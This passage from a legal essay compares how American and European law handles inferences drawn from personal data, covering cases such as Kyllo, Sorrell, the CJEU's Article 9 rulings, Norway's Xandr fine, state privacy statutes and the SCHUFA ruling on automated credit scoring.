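Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that the agents had measured only the outside of the house. Heat that leaves a building is available to anyone, and a neighbour might notice snow melting faster on one part of the roof. The imager could not show the lamps or the plants, so the agents had to infer from the warm walls what was inside. Stevens thought drawing a conclusion from publicly available information could not be a search.

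Scalia answered that this would permit far more intrusive devices, such as an ultrasound scanner that works through walls, because somebody would have to interpret their signals too. In an earlier case, police had inferred from a radio beeper that a can of ether was inside a house, and the court had treated their monitoring of the beeper as a search. Scalia therefore rejected what he called the "novel proposition that inference insulates a search".

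But the majority did not hold that an inference alone can be a search. In a footnote, Scalia wrote that if Stevens meant only that an inference is not a search, "we certainly agree". The majority treated the measurement of heat as the search, even though the agents had to interpret the result. If an agent had seen the snow melting unevenly and guessed that lamps were the cause, Kyllo would have had no claim.

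*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied the same idea to phone records. Without a warrant, the FBI obtained 127 days of location data about Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, from phone companies. The 12,898 location points were imprecise, and the government argued that the police had to infer where he had been. Chief Justice John Roberts repeated that relying on inference does not stop something from being a search, and noted that the police could combine the data with other information to reconstruct Carpenter's movements. The court held, again by five votes to four, that obtaining the data was a search and that the police would generally need a warrant for such records.

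The phone companies already held the data lawfully, so *Carpenter* is closer to the German ruling than *Kyllo* is. However, the wrong was still that the government acquired the records. Neither American case clearly settles whether police who lawfully hold records may later run new software on them. The German court treats that later analysis as a new interference, while an American defendant would have to persuade a court to extend *Carpenter* to get the same result.

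*Kyllo*'s protection may also shrink as technology spreads, because Scalia left open what happens once a device is in general public use. The German court's comparison with what officers could find out by hand does not depend on how common a device is. Neither ruling would have helped Target's customers, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and the German case concerned police powers.

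### Sorrell and the free-speech objection

In the United States, a company can argue that an inference ban violates its right to free speech. The leading case involved a Vermont law similar to the French one, except that it protected doctors. When American pharmacies fill a prescription, they record who wrote it. Data companies such as IMS Health bought these records and analysed what each doctor prescribed. They leased the results to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives used them to decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them.

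Vermont barred pharmacies from selling records that identified the prescribing doctor for marketing, and drug manufacturers from using them for that purpose, unless the doctor consented. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the restrictions by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. He found that Vermont had singled out marketing by drug manufacturers while letting others, such as academic researchers, use the same information. He concluded that the state could not burden one side's speech out of fear that it would persuade doctors.

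Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, viewing the restriction as an ordinary regulation of commerce. He reasoned that governments routinely restrict what businesses do with information, and that pharmacies had this information only because the law required them to record it. He warned that if every such restriction had to pass a demanding free-speech test, judges could second-guess a great deal of economic regulation.

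Kennedy did not rule out privacy laws. He suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed the sale or disclosure of the records in only a few well-justified circumstances, as federal health privacy law does. Legislators often make an inference ban narrow to avoid restricting useful research, but after *Sorrell*, a ban that targets one disfavoured speaker or message may be easier to strike down than one that covers nearly everyone.

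### Asking and relying in Philadelphia

Philadelphia passed its ordinance to reduce pay gaps affecting women and minorities. An employer that bases pay on an applicant's last salary can carry over the effects of earlier discrimination, even without intending to. According to Justia's summary of *Greater Philadelphia Chamber Commerce v. City of Philadelphia* (2020), the ordinance bans employers from asking about an applicant's wage history and from relying on it when setting or negotiating pay. The ban on relying does not apply if the applicant knowingly and willingly volunteered the figure.

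The local chamber of commerce sued on free-speech grounds. It conceded that the pay gap exists and that the city has a substantial interest in closing it, but argued the city had hardly any evidence for its approach. In 2018 a federal district judge blocked the ban on asking about applicants' pay history but upheld the ban on relying on it, according to the City of Philadelphia (2020). In February 2020 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld both bans.

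The appeals court treated the ban on relying on wage history as a regulation of conduct. Setting a salary is not speech that the First Amendment protects, so the city did not need to pass a free-speech test. The ban on asking about wage history does restrict speech, but Cozen O'Connor's *Third Circuit Upholds Philadelphia Wage History Ordinance* explains that the court classed such questions as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The appeals court found the city's evidence sufficient, although the district judge had found it too speculative.

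### Which inference bans would survive

Vermont and Philadelphia both restricted how businesses could use information, but only Philadelphia won in court. The most important difference is that drug companies used doctors' prescribing records to prepare sales pitches, which are speech, while employers used applicants' wage histories to set salaries. American legislatures can therefore forbid a company to hire, fire, set prices or insure on the basis of an inference much more easily than they can forbid it to say something.

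| What the law would forbid | Closest comparison | Likely result in an American court |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to hire someone because of a genetic test | Philadelphia's ban on relying | Survives |
| Asking an applicant about family medical history | Philadelphia's ban on asking | Probably survives |
| Sending a customer coupons because of a pregnancy score | Vermont's ban on marketing uses | In serious doubt, because an advertisement is speech |
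| Computing a pregnancy score and keeping it | Kennedy's statement that creating information is speech | Unsettled |
| Telling a pregnant woman the sex of her foetus | Truthful speech to someone who wants to hear it | Almost certainly fails |
| Publishing a comparison of named judges | Truthful speech about public officials | Almost certainly fails |

The hardest case is a ban on drawing a conclusion that nobody communicates. A company could quote Kennedy to argue that computing a score creates information. A state could reply that a score used only by an automatic pricing system expresses nothing to anyone, and that Kennedy did not have to decide whether every dataset counts as speech. California's ban on inferring workers' emotions may raise this question, although the state can also defend it as a limit on how employers monitor their staff.

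European courts would probably uphold more of these bans than American courts would. The Conseil constitutionnel accepted a criminal ban on analysing public documents after checking little more than whether Parliament had a good reason and had treated litigants fairly. A court that followed its approach would readily uphold a ban on pregnancy scores. A court that tested for proportionality, as Germany's did when it reviewed the police powers, would examine the French ban more closely, including its lack of an exception for research. But it would weigh the judge's interests against the researcher's, whereas an American court would start from a strong presumption that the researcher may publish.

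## Treating a sensitive inference as sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to listed traits such as health and religion, whereas France's ban on profiling judges prohibits specific conclusions. Courts applying the GDPR protect a conclusion about one of these traits as if the person had disclosed it. If a supermarket in France works out from a customer's shopping that she is pregnant, it needs the same legal justification to record that as if she had told the cashier.

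Treating a sensitive inference as sensitive data spares legislators from writing a separate ban for every inference. It is weaker than a ban, because a company may still draw the inference if the customer explicitly agrees. It also leaves courts to decide how much ordinary information should be protected because somebody could draw a sensitive inference from it.

### What Article 9 protects

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits "processing" sensitive data, which includes storing and analysing it. The ban applies to data "revealing" someone's race or ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs or membership of a trade union, and to data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

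Article 9 of the GDPR has ten exceptions to its ban on processing sensitive data. The most useful one for businesses is explicit consent. Others cover medical care, legal claims and information that people have clearly made public themselves. Companies often rely on their legitimate interests to justify processing ordinary data, but Article 9 has no such exception. So whether a dataset counts as sensitive often determines whether a company needs explicit consent to use it.

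Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" religious beliefs and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. It doesn't mention inferences. A record can reveal something it doesn't state, but "concerning" could be read as requiring a closer link. Inferences about health and sexuality would then have less protection than inferences about religion.

### Three rulings from the EU's Court of Justice

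The first case came from Lithuania, where people who run publicly funded bodies must declare their interests. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the declarations, which an ethics commission published online, included information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". The commission sanctioned a man known as OT for failing to file a declaration. The form did not ask about sexual orientation, but readers could infer it from the name of a person's partner.

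In August 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of the official's partner counts as processing sensitive data. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* notes that the name is not inherently sensitive, but readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court rejected the narrower reading of "concerning" because it would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others. The ruling applied even though the commission published the declarations to expose conflicts of interest and did not intend to reveal anyone's sexuality.

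The second case, Meta Platforms, concerned the records that Facebook's owner kept of users' visits to other websites. Germany's competition authority had ordered the company to stop combining these records with Facebook accounts without consent. In July 2023 the Court of Justice held that linking an account to a visit to, say, a gay dating site can count as processing sensitive data, whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. The court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9.

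The third case began when a German pharmacist sued a competitor, the Lindenapotheke, for selling medicines on Amazon without customers' explicit consent to the use of their health data. The medicines were available only from pharmacies, but some did not need a prescription. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, proposed looking at all the circumstances. Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* summarises the reasoning that people often buy such medicines to keep in a cupboard or for somebody else.

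In October 2024, the judges took a broader view and held that an order for such a medicine is health data, with or without a prescription. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR* reports that "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for the customer is enough. If the order identifies a relative as the patient, it can be health data about the relative. The judges relied on the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection. The Swiss site datenrecht.ch calls that aim the "all-purpose weapon" of data protection law, a fair criticism because it would support almost any extension of Article 9.

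| Case | Data | What it may reveal | Does the company's intention matter? | Does accuracy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT (2022) | A partner's name in a public declaration | Sexual orientation | Not discussed separately, but a different aim was no defence | Not decided |
| Meta Platforms (2023) | Visits to other websites, linked to a Facebook account | Any trait on the list | No | No |
| Lindenapotheke (2024) | A customer's name, address and medicine order | Health | No | No; some probability is enough |

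Because accuracy does not matter, Article 9 protects people whom a classifier wrongly flags as well as those it flags correctly. But the court has not said how probable a conclusion must be. Suppose a share $p$ of the population has a trait, and a share $q$ of the people with a certain record has it. A court could require

$$q > 0.5 \qquad \text{or only} \qquad q > p$$

The first test is whether the person probably has the trait, and the second is only whether the record makes the trait more likely than it was before. In the study of Facebook Likes, about 4.3% of the men were gay, as were roughly 15% of the men a model like the study's would flag. The flagged men's Likes would pass only the second test, and so would a single Like for Britney Spears. Almost any record changes the probability of some sensitive trait, so the second test would leave very little data outside Article 9.

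### Norway's fine on Xandr

Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. Its data protection authority recently had an easier case to decide, because most users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, have one of the traits that the data suggests. On 2 October 2026 the authority fined Xandr, an advertising company now owned by Microsoft, NOK 92 million (about €8.5 million) for passing on Grindr users' data. Digi.no's *Datatilsynet gir Microsoft-selskap rekordbot* (2026) reports that this is the authority's largest fine to date.

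Xandr ran automatic auctions for advertising space. When someone opened Grindr, the app sent information about them to Xandr, which offered the space to advertisers. Potentially thousands of companies could receive the information, including those that did not win the auction. According to *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), a summary published by the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection regulators, the Norwegian authority found that Xandr processed at least the fact that someone was using Grindr, their advertising ID (a code that identifies a phone to advertisers) and their IP address. The authority held that these were data concerning sexual orientation, although none of them states anyone's orientation.

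Grindr had already contested this point in its own case. It argued that using the app does not reveal a person's orientation and that the authority relied on "ill-founded, sweeping, and discriminatory assumptions", according to Sourcepoint's *Norway DPA's privacy fine against Grindr affirmed on appeal*. The argument has some force, because a straight person can install Grindr out of curiosity, and many users might object to a regulator deciding what their choice of app reveals about them. The body that heard Grindr's appeal answered that a user very likely belongs to a sexual minority, even if nobody can tell which minority. In October 2025, Norway's Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld a NOK 65 million fine on Grindr. Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr* reports that the court also found users' consent invalid because they had to give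 it to use the service.

Xandr argued that it was only following Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent. The authority rejected both arguments. It found that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from it (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). It held that each company must check for itself that consent is valid. It also found that Xandr deleted documentation about Grindr users' data while knowing it was under investigation.

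The authority based the maximum fine on Xandr's turnover rather than Microsoft's, which capped it at €20 million. Under the GDPR's formula, a cap of 4% of Microsoft's worldwide turnover would have been in the billions. Microsoft stressed that the events predate its purchase of Xandr in 2022. Xandr had three weeks to appeal to Norway's Privacy Appeals Board, and it is unclear whether it did.

The case took almost seven years. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in January 2020 about conduct that ended that April. Rijo's *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine* (2026) counts three periods, totalling 1,702 days, in which the decision records no step in the investigation. The authority may have been working on the case internally, but it reduced the fine because of the delay. Even a large fine does little to deter a company if the authority imposes it six years after the conduct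 ended and the company has since changed owners.

The Consumer Council could bring this complaint because the data left people's phones. A security firm, mnemonic, tested the apps in 2019 and recorded what they sent and to whom. Such a test could not have found a pregnancy score that a retailer computed on its own servers.

### The attempt to narrow Article 9

In 2025 the European Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data and AI laws. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 of the GDPR to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait. The names of officials' partners and most medicine orders would have lost that protection. Xandr could have argued that using an app does not directly reveal anyone's sexual orientation.

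The Commission dropped this limit from the proposal it published on 19 November 2025. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposals To Reform Data And AI Laws* (Marrache, 2025) calls the limit the most controversial part of the leaked version. The published text adds two exceptions to Article 9. One lets people prove their identity with biometric data that stays under their sole control. The other lets companies process sensitive data while developing or operating an AI system. Developers would have to try to keep sensitive data out and remove any they found. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the data from appearing in the system's outputs.

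The AI exception mostly treats sensitive data as something that enters a training set by accident. It is less clear what a developer should do about a trait that appears nowhere in the training data, and so has no record to remove, but that the finished model can infer from a user's messages.

The Commission's proposal could also have weakened Article 9 indirectly by changing the definition of personal data, since Article 9 protects only information about an identifiable person. Information would have counted as personal for a company only if that company was reasonably able to identify the person. An advertising company could have argued that it knew a phone's code but not whose phone it was. noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) says that large technology companies lobbied for this result. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, is not neutral, because it helped bring the complaint against Xandr, but the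 argument about phone codes would have been an obvious one for Xandr to try.

The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council would leave the definition of personal data formally unchanged but add rules on data from which companies have removed direct identifiers. It would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, with a right for people to object. Companies would still need an exception under Article 9 to train on sensitive data, because legitimate interests are a ground under Article 6.

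The European Parliament plans to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions will then negotiate. Until they agree, the current Article 9 and the court's broad reading of it still apply. The package would also loosen the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

### Colorado, Maryland and California

American states have mostly written inferences into their statutes or regulations, which leaves their courts less to interpret. Colorado's privacy rules define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions that a company draws from personal data and that are "used to indicate" a trait such as religion, health, sexual orientation or citizenship. The underlying records don't become sensitive just because someone could draw such a conclusion. A phone company that stores a customer's location near a mosque makes a sensitive inference only when it uses that location to label the customer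 a Muslim.

A company in Colorado generally needs consent to make a sensitive inference. Consent isn't required if the purpose would be obvious to the customer, but the company must then delete the inference within 24 hours and may not share it. Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer writing for IAPP, a professional association, points out that asking for consent assumes the company can reach the person. She gives the hypothetical example of a smart home assistant that detects a user's spouse coming home late and starts recommending supplements for insomnia. The spouse never signed up for anything, so the company has no screen on which to ask them for consent.

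Maryland went further with House Bill 711, which became law without the governor's signature on 31 May 2026 and took effect on 1 July. Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026) expands sensitive data to include any data that a company infers from personal data and that "is used to indicate" a sensitive trait. Sourcepoint's *Maryland Becomes First State to Ban Targeted Food Pricing* (2026) calls this definition broader than any other state's because it covers inferences about every type of sensitive data on the list. Colorado's definition omits inferences about genetic data, biometric data and whether someone is a child. A shop that used software to spot genetic syndromes in customers' faces might therefore break Maryland's law, even though the software analyses no DNA. An employer that used the software on job applicants would not break the law, because it protects only consumers.

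As introduced, the *Data Privacy Act* (Charkoudian, Solomon and Wolek, 2026) would have defined sensitive data to include any personal data processed "for the purpose of identifying" a sensitive trait. That would have covered the raw records as soon as a company fed them into a model to find, say, its Muslim customers. The enacted wording instead covers the label the model produces. This makes a violation easier to prove, since an investigator who finds the label in use does not need to show what the company originally intended.

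Maryland's restrictions on sensitive data are also unusually strict. A company may not sell such data at all, and may collect, process or share it only if doing so is strictly necessary for a specific product or service that the customer requested. Consent to the inference is not enough. Someone who buys lotion has not requested a pregnancy score, so Target would have no good argument that it needed to keep or use one. For ordinary retailers, this comes close to a ban on inferring any trait on the list.

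The Maryland law still has gaps. It permits processing to prevent fraud and other illegal activity. It also excludes publicly available information from personal data, so a company that inferred someone's religion entirely from public posts could argue that the inference rule does not apply. Some companies may use *Sorrell* to challenge the restrictions as limits on speech. But Justice Kennedy faulted Vermont's law for singling out one industry's marketing, and Maryland's law binds most businesses.

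California gives people more access to inferences but does less to stop companies from making them. Its consumer privacy law treats an inference as personal information if a business draws it to create a profile of someone's characteristics or preferences. In 2022 the state's Attorney General concluded that people's right to know what a business holds about them covers inferences the business generated itself, according to PubKGroup's *California AG Issues First CCPA Opinion*. Dickey notes that this includes inferences drawn from public information. The business must disclose the inferences but does not have to explain its algorithm. A Target customer in California could therefore request her pregnancy score, though she would first have to suspect that one existed.

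California also lets people restrict how businesses use their sensitive information, but only if a business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them. A pharmacy could use a customer's address and prescription to deliver her medicine, but she could restrict it from using the prescription to infer what kind of customer she is.

### Gravy Analytics

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried to restrict sensitive inferences without a statute that mentions them. In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics, a company that collected and sold phone location data, of unfair business practices. Gravy had drawn virtual boundaries around places such as churches and the sites of medical events, then sold lists of people whose phones had been inside them. In one count of its complaint, the FTC challenged the sale of the raw location data. In another, it alleged that selling sensitive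 inferences about matters such as health, politics and religion was unfair in itself.

Gravy settled, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The order bars the company from selling or using sensitive location data, except in limited cases involving national security or law enforcement. No court ruled on whether selling an inference can be unfair separately from selling the data behind it.

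Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who became its chair in January 2025, supported the charge that Gravy sold location data without proper consent but dissented on the charge about inferences. He argued that the FTC Act does not limit what a company may infer from data it acquired lawfully. On that view, Gravy broke the law in how it obtained and sold people's locations, but working out from them who goes to church was not a separate violation. Under his leadership, the agency is therefore unlikely to bring a case about inferences alone.

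### Solove's objection

In a 2024 article, *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove argued that sensitive data is an unworkable category because ordinary data so often reveals sensitive traits. This objection applies to every law in this group. In an October 2026 essay, he says that AI has made the problem worse. People's homes can reveal their religion, and their groceries can reveal their health. He adds that companies cannot list in advance which data is sensitive, because researchers keep finding unexpected inferences.

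Daniel Solove thinks sensitive-data laws run into trouble whether or not they cover inferences. If a law ignores inferences, a company barred from asking about religion can infer it from other data. If a law protects all data that could support a sensitive inference, nearly all data becomes sensitive. A European supermarket would then need explicit consent to keep its loyalty-card records, and most customers would click through the consent form without reading it. His 2024 article proposed dropping the category of sensitive data and regulating data according to how companies use it and how much harm or risk that use creates.

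The Court of Justice's rulings make this objection stronger. The court has held that Article 9 applies regardless of intention or accuracy, and that one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under it. Regulators pursue clear cases such as Grindr, and none has fined a supermarket for recording who buys vitamins. But a rule that most companies break and regulators rarely enforce gives regulators wide discretion and leaves companies with little idea of what they must change.

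The objection is much weaker against laws that depend on what a company actually does. Under Colorado's and Maryland's definitions of inferred data, an inference becomes sensitive only when a company uses it to indicate a sensitive trait, however many such traits a receipt could reveal. California's exception for companies with no purpose of inferring characteristics works similarly. Solove also prefers regulating use, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether legislators should keep a list of protected traits. A list seems worth keeping, because companies can check in advance which labels to avoid, whereas under a general test of harm they would have to guess.

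Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* would go beyond individual pieces of data and regulate a model's capability to make sensitive inferences, partly through mandatory impact assessments. This would catch problems earlier than a rule about use. But a model that can analyze groceries well enough to suggest recipes for a diabetic can probably also infer who is diabetic, so forbidding the capability without losing the useful product would be hard.

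A test based on actual use has its own weakness when one company holds the data and another draws the inference. The table compares the two approaches and leaves out any other rules that might apply.

| Situation | If the law asks what the data could reveal | If the law asks how the company used the data |
|---|---|---|
| A supermarket keeps records of halal meat purchases and never analyses them | Possibly sensitive | Not sensitive |
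| The supermarket labels those customers as Muslim | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| The supermarket sells the unlabelled records to a broker, which labels the customers | Possibly sensitive for both companies | Sensitive only for the broker |
| A public register names each official's partner | Sensitive | Not sensitive for the register, whatever its readers conclude |

OT's partner and Grindr's users needed protection from what other people would infer. The ethics commission had no interest in anyone's orientation, and Xandr could expose thousands of users to companies able to label them as gay without labelling any of them itself. Once an organisation publishes or sells data, it cannot control what recipients conclude from it and usually never finds out. So there is a good case for judging data that an organisation passes on by what it could reveal, and data that it keeps by how the organisation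 actually uses it.

Even for data that a company keeps, a test of actual use works only if the company has labeled people with the sensitive trait. If a pricing model charged Muslim customers more because of what they buy, without marking anyone as Muslim, the company could say that it never used anything to "indicate" religion.

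## Article 22 of the GDPR and automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR regulates automated decisions about people, whether or not the system labels them first. For example, a pricing model that never labels anyone as Muslim still sets a price for each customer. The article covers only important decisions, such as an automatic refusal of a loan. A few extra cents on groceries would almost certainly not count.

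### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, reliability or performance at work.

A company may fully automate an important decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Even under these exceptions, the company may base the decision on sensitive data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and only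 with suitable safeguards in place.

The text of Article 22 restricts decisions and does not ban any inference. It does not stop a bank from computing the chance that a customer will default, keeping the figure and showing it to a loan officer. If the officer then genuinely decides to refuse the loan, Article 22 does not apply, even if a computer would have refused it for the same reason. Apart from its limit on sensitive data, Article 22 is not a use ban like GINA either, because it names no conclusion that the bank must ignore.

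### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. It sells the resulting scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong.

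SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the logic behind the score. The lender might have had to explain it, but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be the automated decision.

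In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had also found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the score significantly affects the applicant.

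The table shows the steps in a loan application, from the data to the refusal. The middle column shows where liability under Article 22 fell according to SCHUFA's interpretation, which the Hesse data protection authority left in place when it rejected the complaint.

| Step | Before the ruling, on SCHUFA's reading | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA gathers payment records | Article 22 does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR does | No change |
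| SCHUFA computes the score | Mere preparation, so no liability | SCHUFA makes the decision if lenders draw strongly on the score, and needs one of the exceptions |
| The bank refuses the loan | Only the bank can be liable, and only if no human really took part | The bank can still be liable for a refusal it automates itself |
| The applicant asks how the score was calculated | SCHUFA need not explain the logic and the bank cannot | SCHUFA must give meaningful information about the logic |

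The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can violate it even if nobody objects. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception for its scoring. The German statute on credit scores regulated the "use" of a score but did not mention producing one, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute qualified as an exception. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

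Article 22 can now prohibit deriving a conclusion, which is about as close as it comes to an inference ban, but the prohibition still depends on what someone else does with the conclusion. If SCHUFA computed the same score and never sent it to anyone, it would not have made a decision about OQ. If banks started giving more weight to an applicant's savings and job, the score might stop counting as a decision even though SCHUFA had changed nothing. A credit agency could try to escape Article 22 by making its customers promise not to rely heavily on its scores, but that promise would do little to help if the banks still refused nearly everyone with a low score.

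The judgment is open to criticism on the wording. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal commentary site, noted that a SCHUFA score is less clearly a decision than a refusal of credit is. In ordinary language, a probability doesn't decide anything. The stronger argument for the ruling is the practical one that it closes a gap. Without it, two companies could split the scoring from the refusal, and nobody would have to explain either one to the applicant.

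The reasoning probably extends beyond credit. If employers rejected nearly every applicant who got a low score from a video-interview company, that company could be making the decision itself. An applicant would then have a claim against it without having to show that anyone meant to detect lies, as they would have to in Massachusetts.

### What a company must explain

In February 2025, the CJEU decided in Dun & Bradstreet Austria how much a scoring company has to reveal. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk, and she wanted to know how the credit company had reached that result.

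The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it, and neither is a description of every step of the calculation. The court suggested that the company might tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, the company could say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

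A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not automatically favor the trade secret. SCHUFA's answer to OQ would therefore no longer be enough.

An explanation like this helps someone correct a wrong entry or improve her chances next time, but it is much less useful for finding a hidden inference. A company can truthfully tell an applicant that her postcode lowered her score without telling her, or even knowing, that the postcode acts as a proxy for her ethnicity. To find that out, someone would have to compare many applicants.

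Regulators have mostly punished companies for how they treated people after an automated decision. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 because it would not explain why its software had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good income and credit record. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for similarly failing to explain automated rejections. Italy's regulator fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because riders had no proper way to contest algorithmic decisions. None of these cases established that a company had made a prohibited inference.

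### Whether the human reviewer matters

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, such token approval does not take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

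Courts have applied a similar test. Uber drivers who lost their accounts over alleged fraud used the GDPR's right of access to find out why. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) cites Uber drivers as an example of workers who defended their rights with such requests. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, so the decisions fell under Article 22.

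It is easy to find reviewers who hardly ever disagree with the software. From 2014 Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job-centre clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. A low rate of changes does not prove that the clerks were careless, since the algorithm might have been right. But it limits how many mistakes they can have fixed. If the algorithm is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and reviewers change a share $v$, the share of its errors that they correct is at most

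$$\frac{v}{e}$$

whenever $v$ is smaller than $e$. If the Polish algorithm put 10% of people in the wrong group, the clerks corrected fewer than a tenth of those errors, even if every change they made was right.

Researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, and that the policies make faulty software look acceptable. His conclusions seem right where a clerk sees only a score and has a few minutes per case.

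But people don't always defer to automated recommendations. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show some of them the wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could check the score against other records and what the caller had told them. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges often set aside the recommendations of a risk tool that the state required them to consider. Under a rule like Article 22, those judges would count as making the decisions themselves, though that didn't necessarily make their decisions better.

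So a regulator should pay more attention to what reviewers know and do than to whether a form has a signature. It could ask how often they change the result, how long they spend on each case and whether they see anything besides the score. Making reviewers record their own view before they see the score would probably help too, because they could not then simply adopt it.

The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a superficial human review. If a loan officer follows an outside agency's score almost every time, the score itself can count as the decision, even if the officer signs the refusal. It is less certain that this reasoning applies when a bank computes the score itself. The bank would then have the information needed to explain the score, so the gap in legal protection that worried the judges would be smaller.

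Human review also doesn't help someone who objects to the company drawing the inference at all, because review is a remedy for mistakes. It can even make the intrusion worse. If an insurer's software infers that a customer is pregnant and raises her price, and she asks for a human to intervene, an employee will read her file and learn about the pregnancy too.

### A right to reasonable inferences

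Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), proposed a rule that would apply before any decision. They argued that the GDPR lets people control the data that goes into an analysis but gives them very little say over how a company evaluates them. They called inferences "economy class" personal data, because the rights to see, correct, delete and object to them are weaker in practice than the same rights over other data.

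Wachter and Mittelstadt blamed the CJEU for much of this. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, the court held that applicants could see the personal data in an official's legal analysis but had no right to the analysis. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script are the candidate's personal data, but that the right to correct data does not let the candidate change wrong answers. They read these cases as meaning that someone who disputes an evaluation must seek a remedy in another area of law.

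Their proposed right would cover "high-risk inferences". These include inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation. They also include inferences that are hard to verify, because they are predictions or opinions, if a company uses them for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, the company would have to justify three things:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
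- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the company's purpose or the type of decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

A lender might want to predict from an applicant's Facebook friends whether she will repay a loan. Her ability to repay is relevant, and the model might be accurate, but the lender would still have to justify judging her by her friends and could fail on that point alone. The right therefore goes further than the explanation that Dun & Bradstreet Austria requires, since a company can explain how it used data about someone's friends without justifying that use.

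The proposal also addresses the detection problem, because a company would have to document inferences that might otherwise leave no trace outside its own systems. But India's Form F shows the risk of relying on paperwork. A company could leave an indefensible inference out of its documents, while regulators spent their time on honest companies with badly written justifications.

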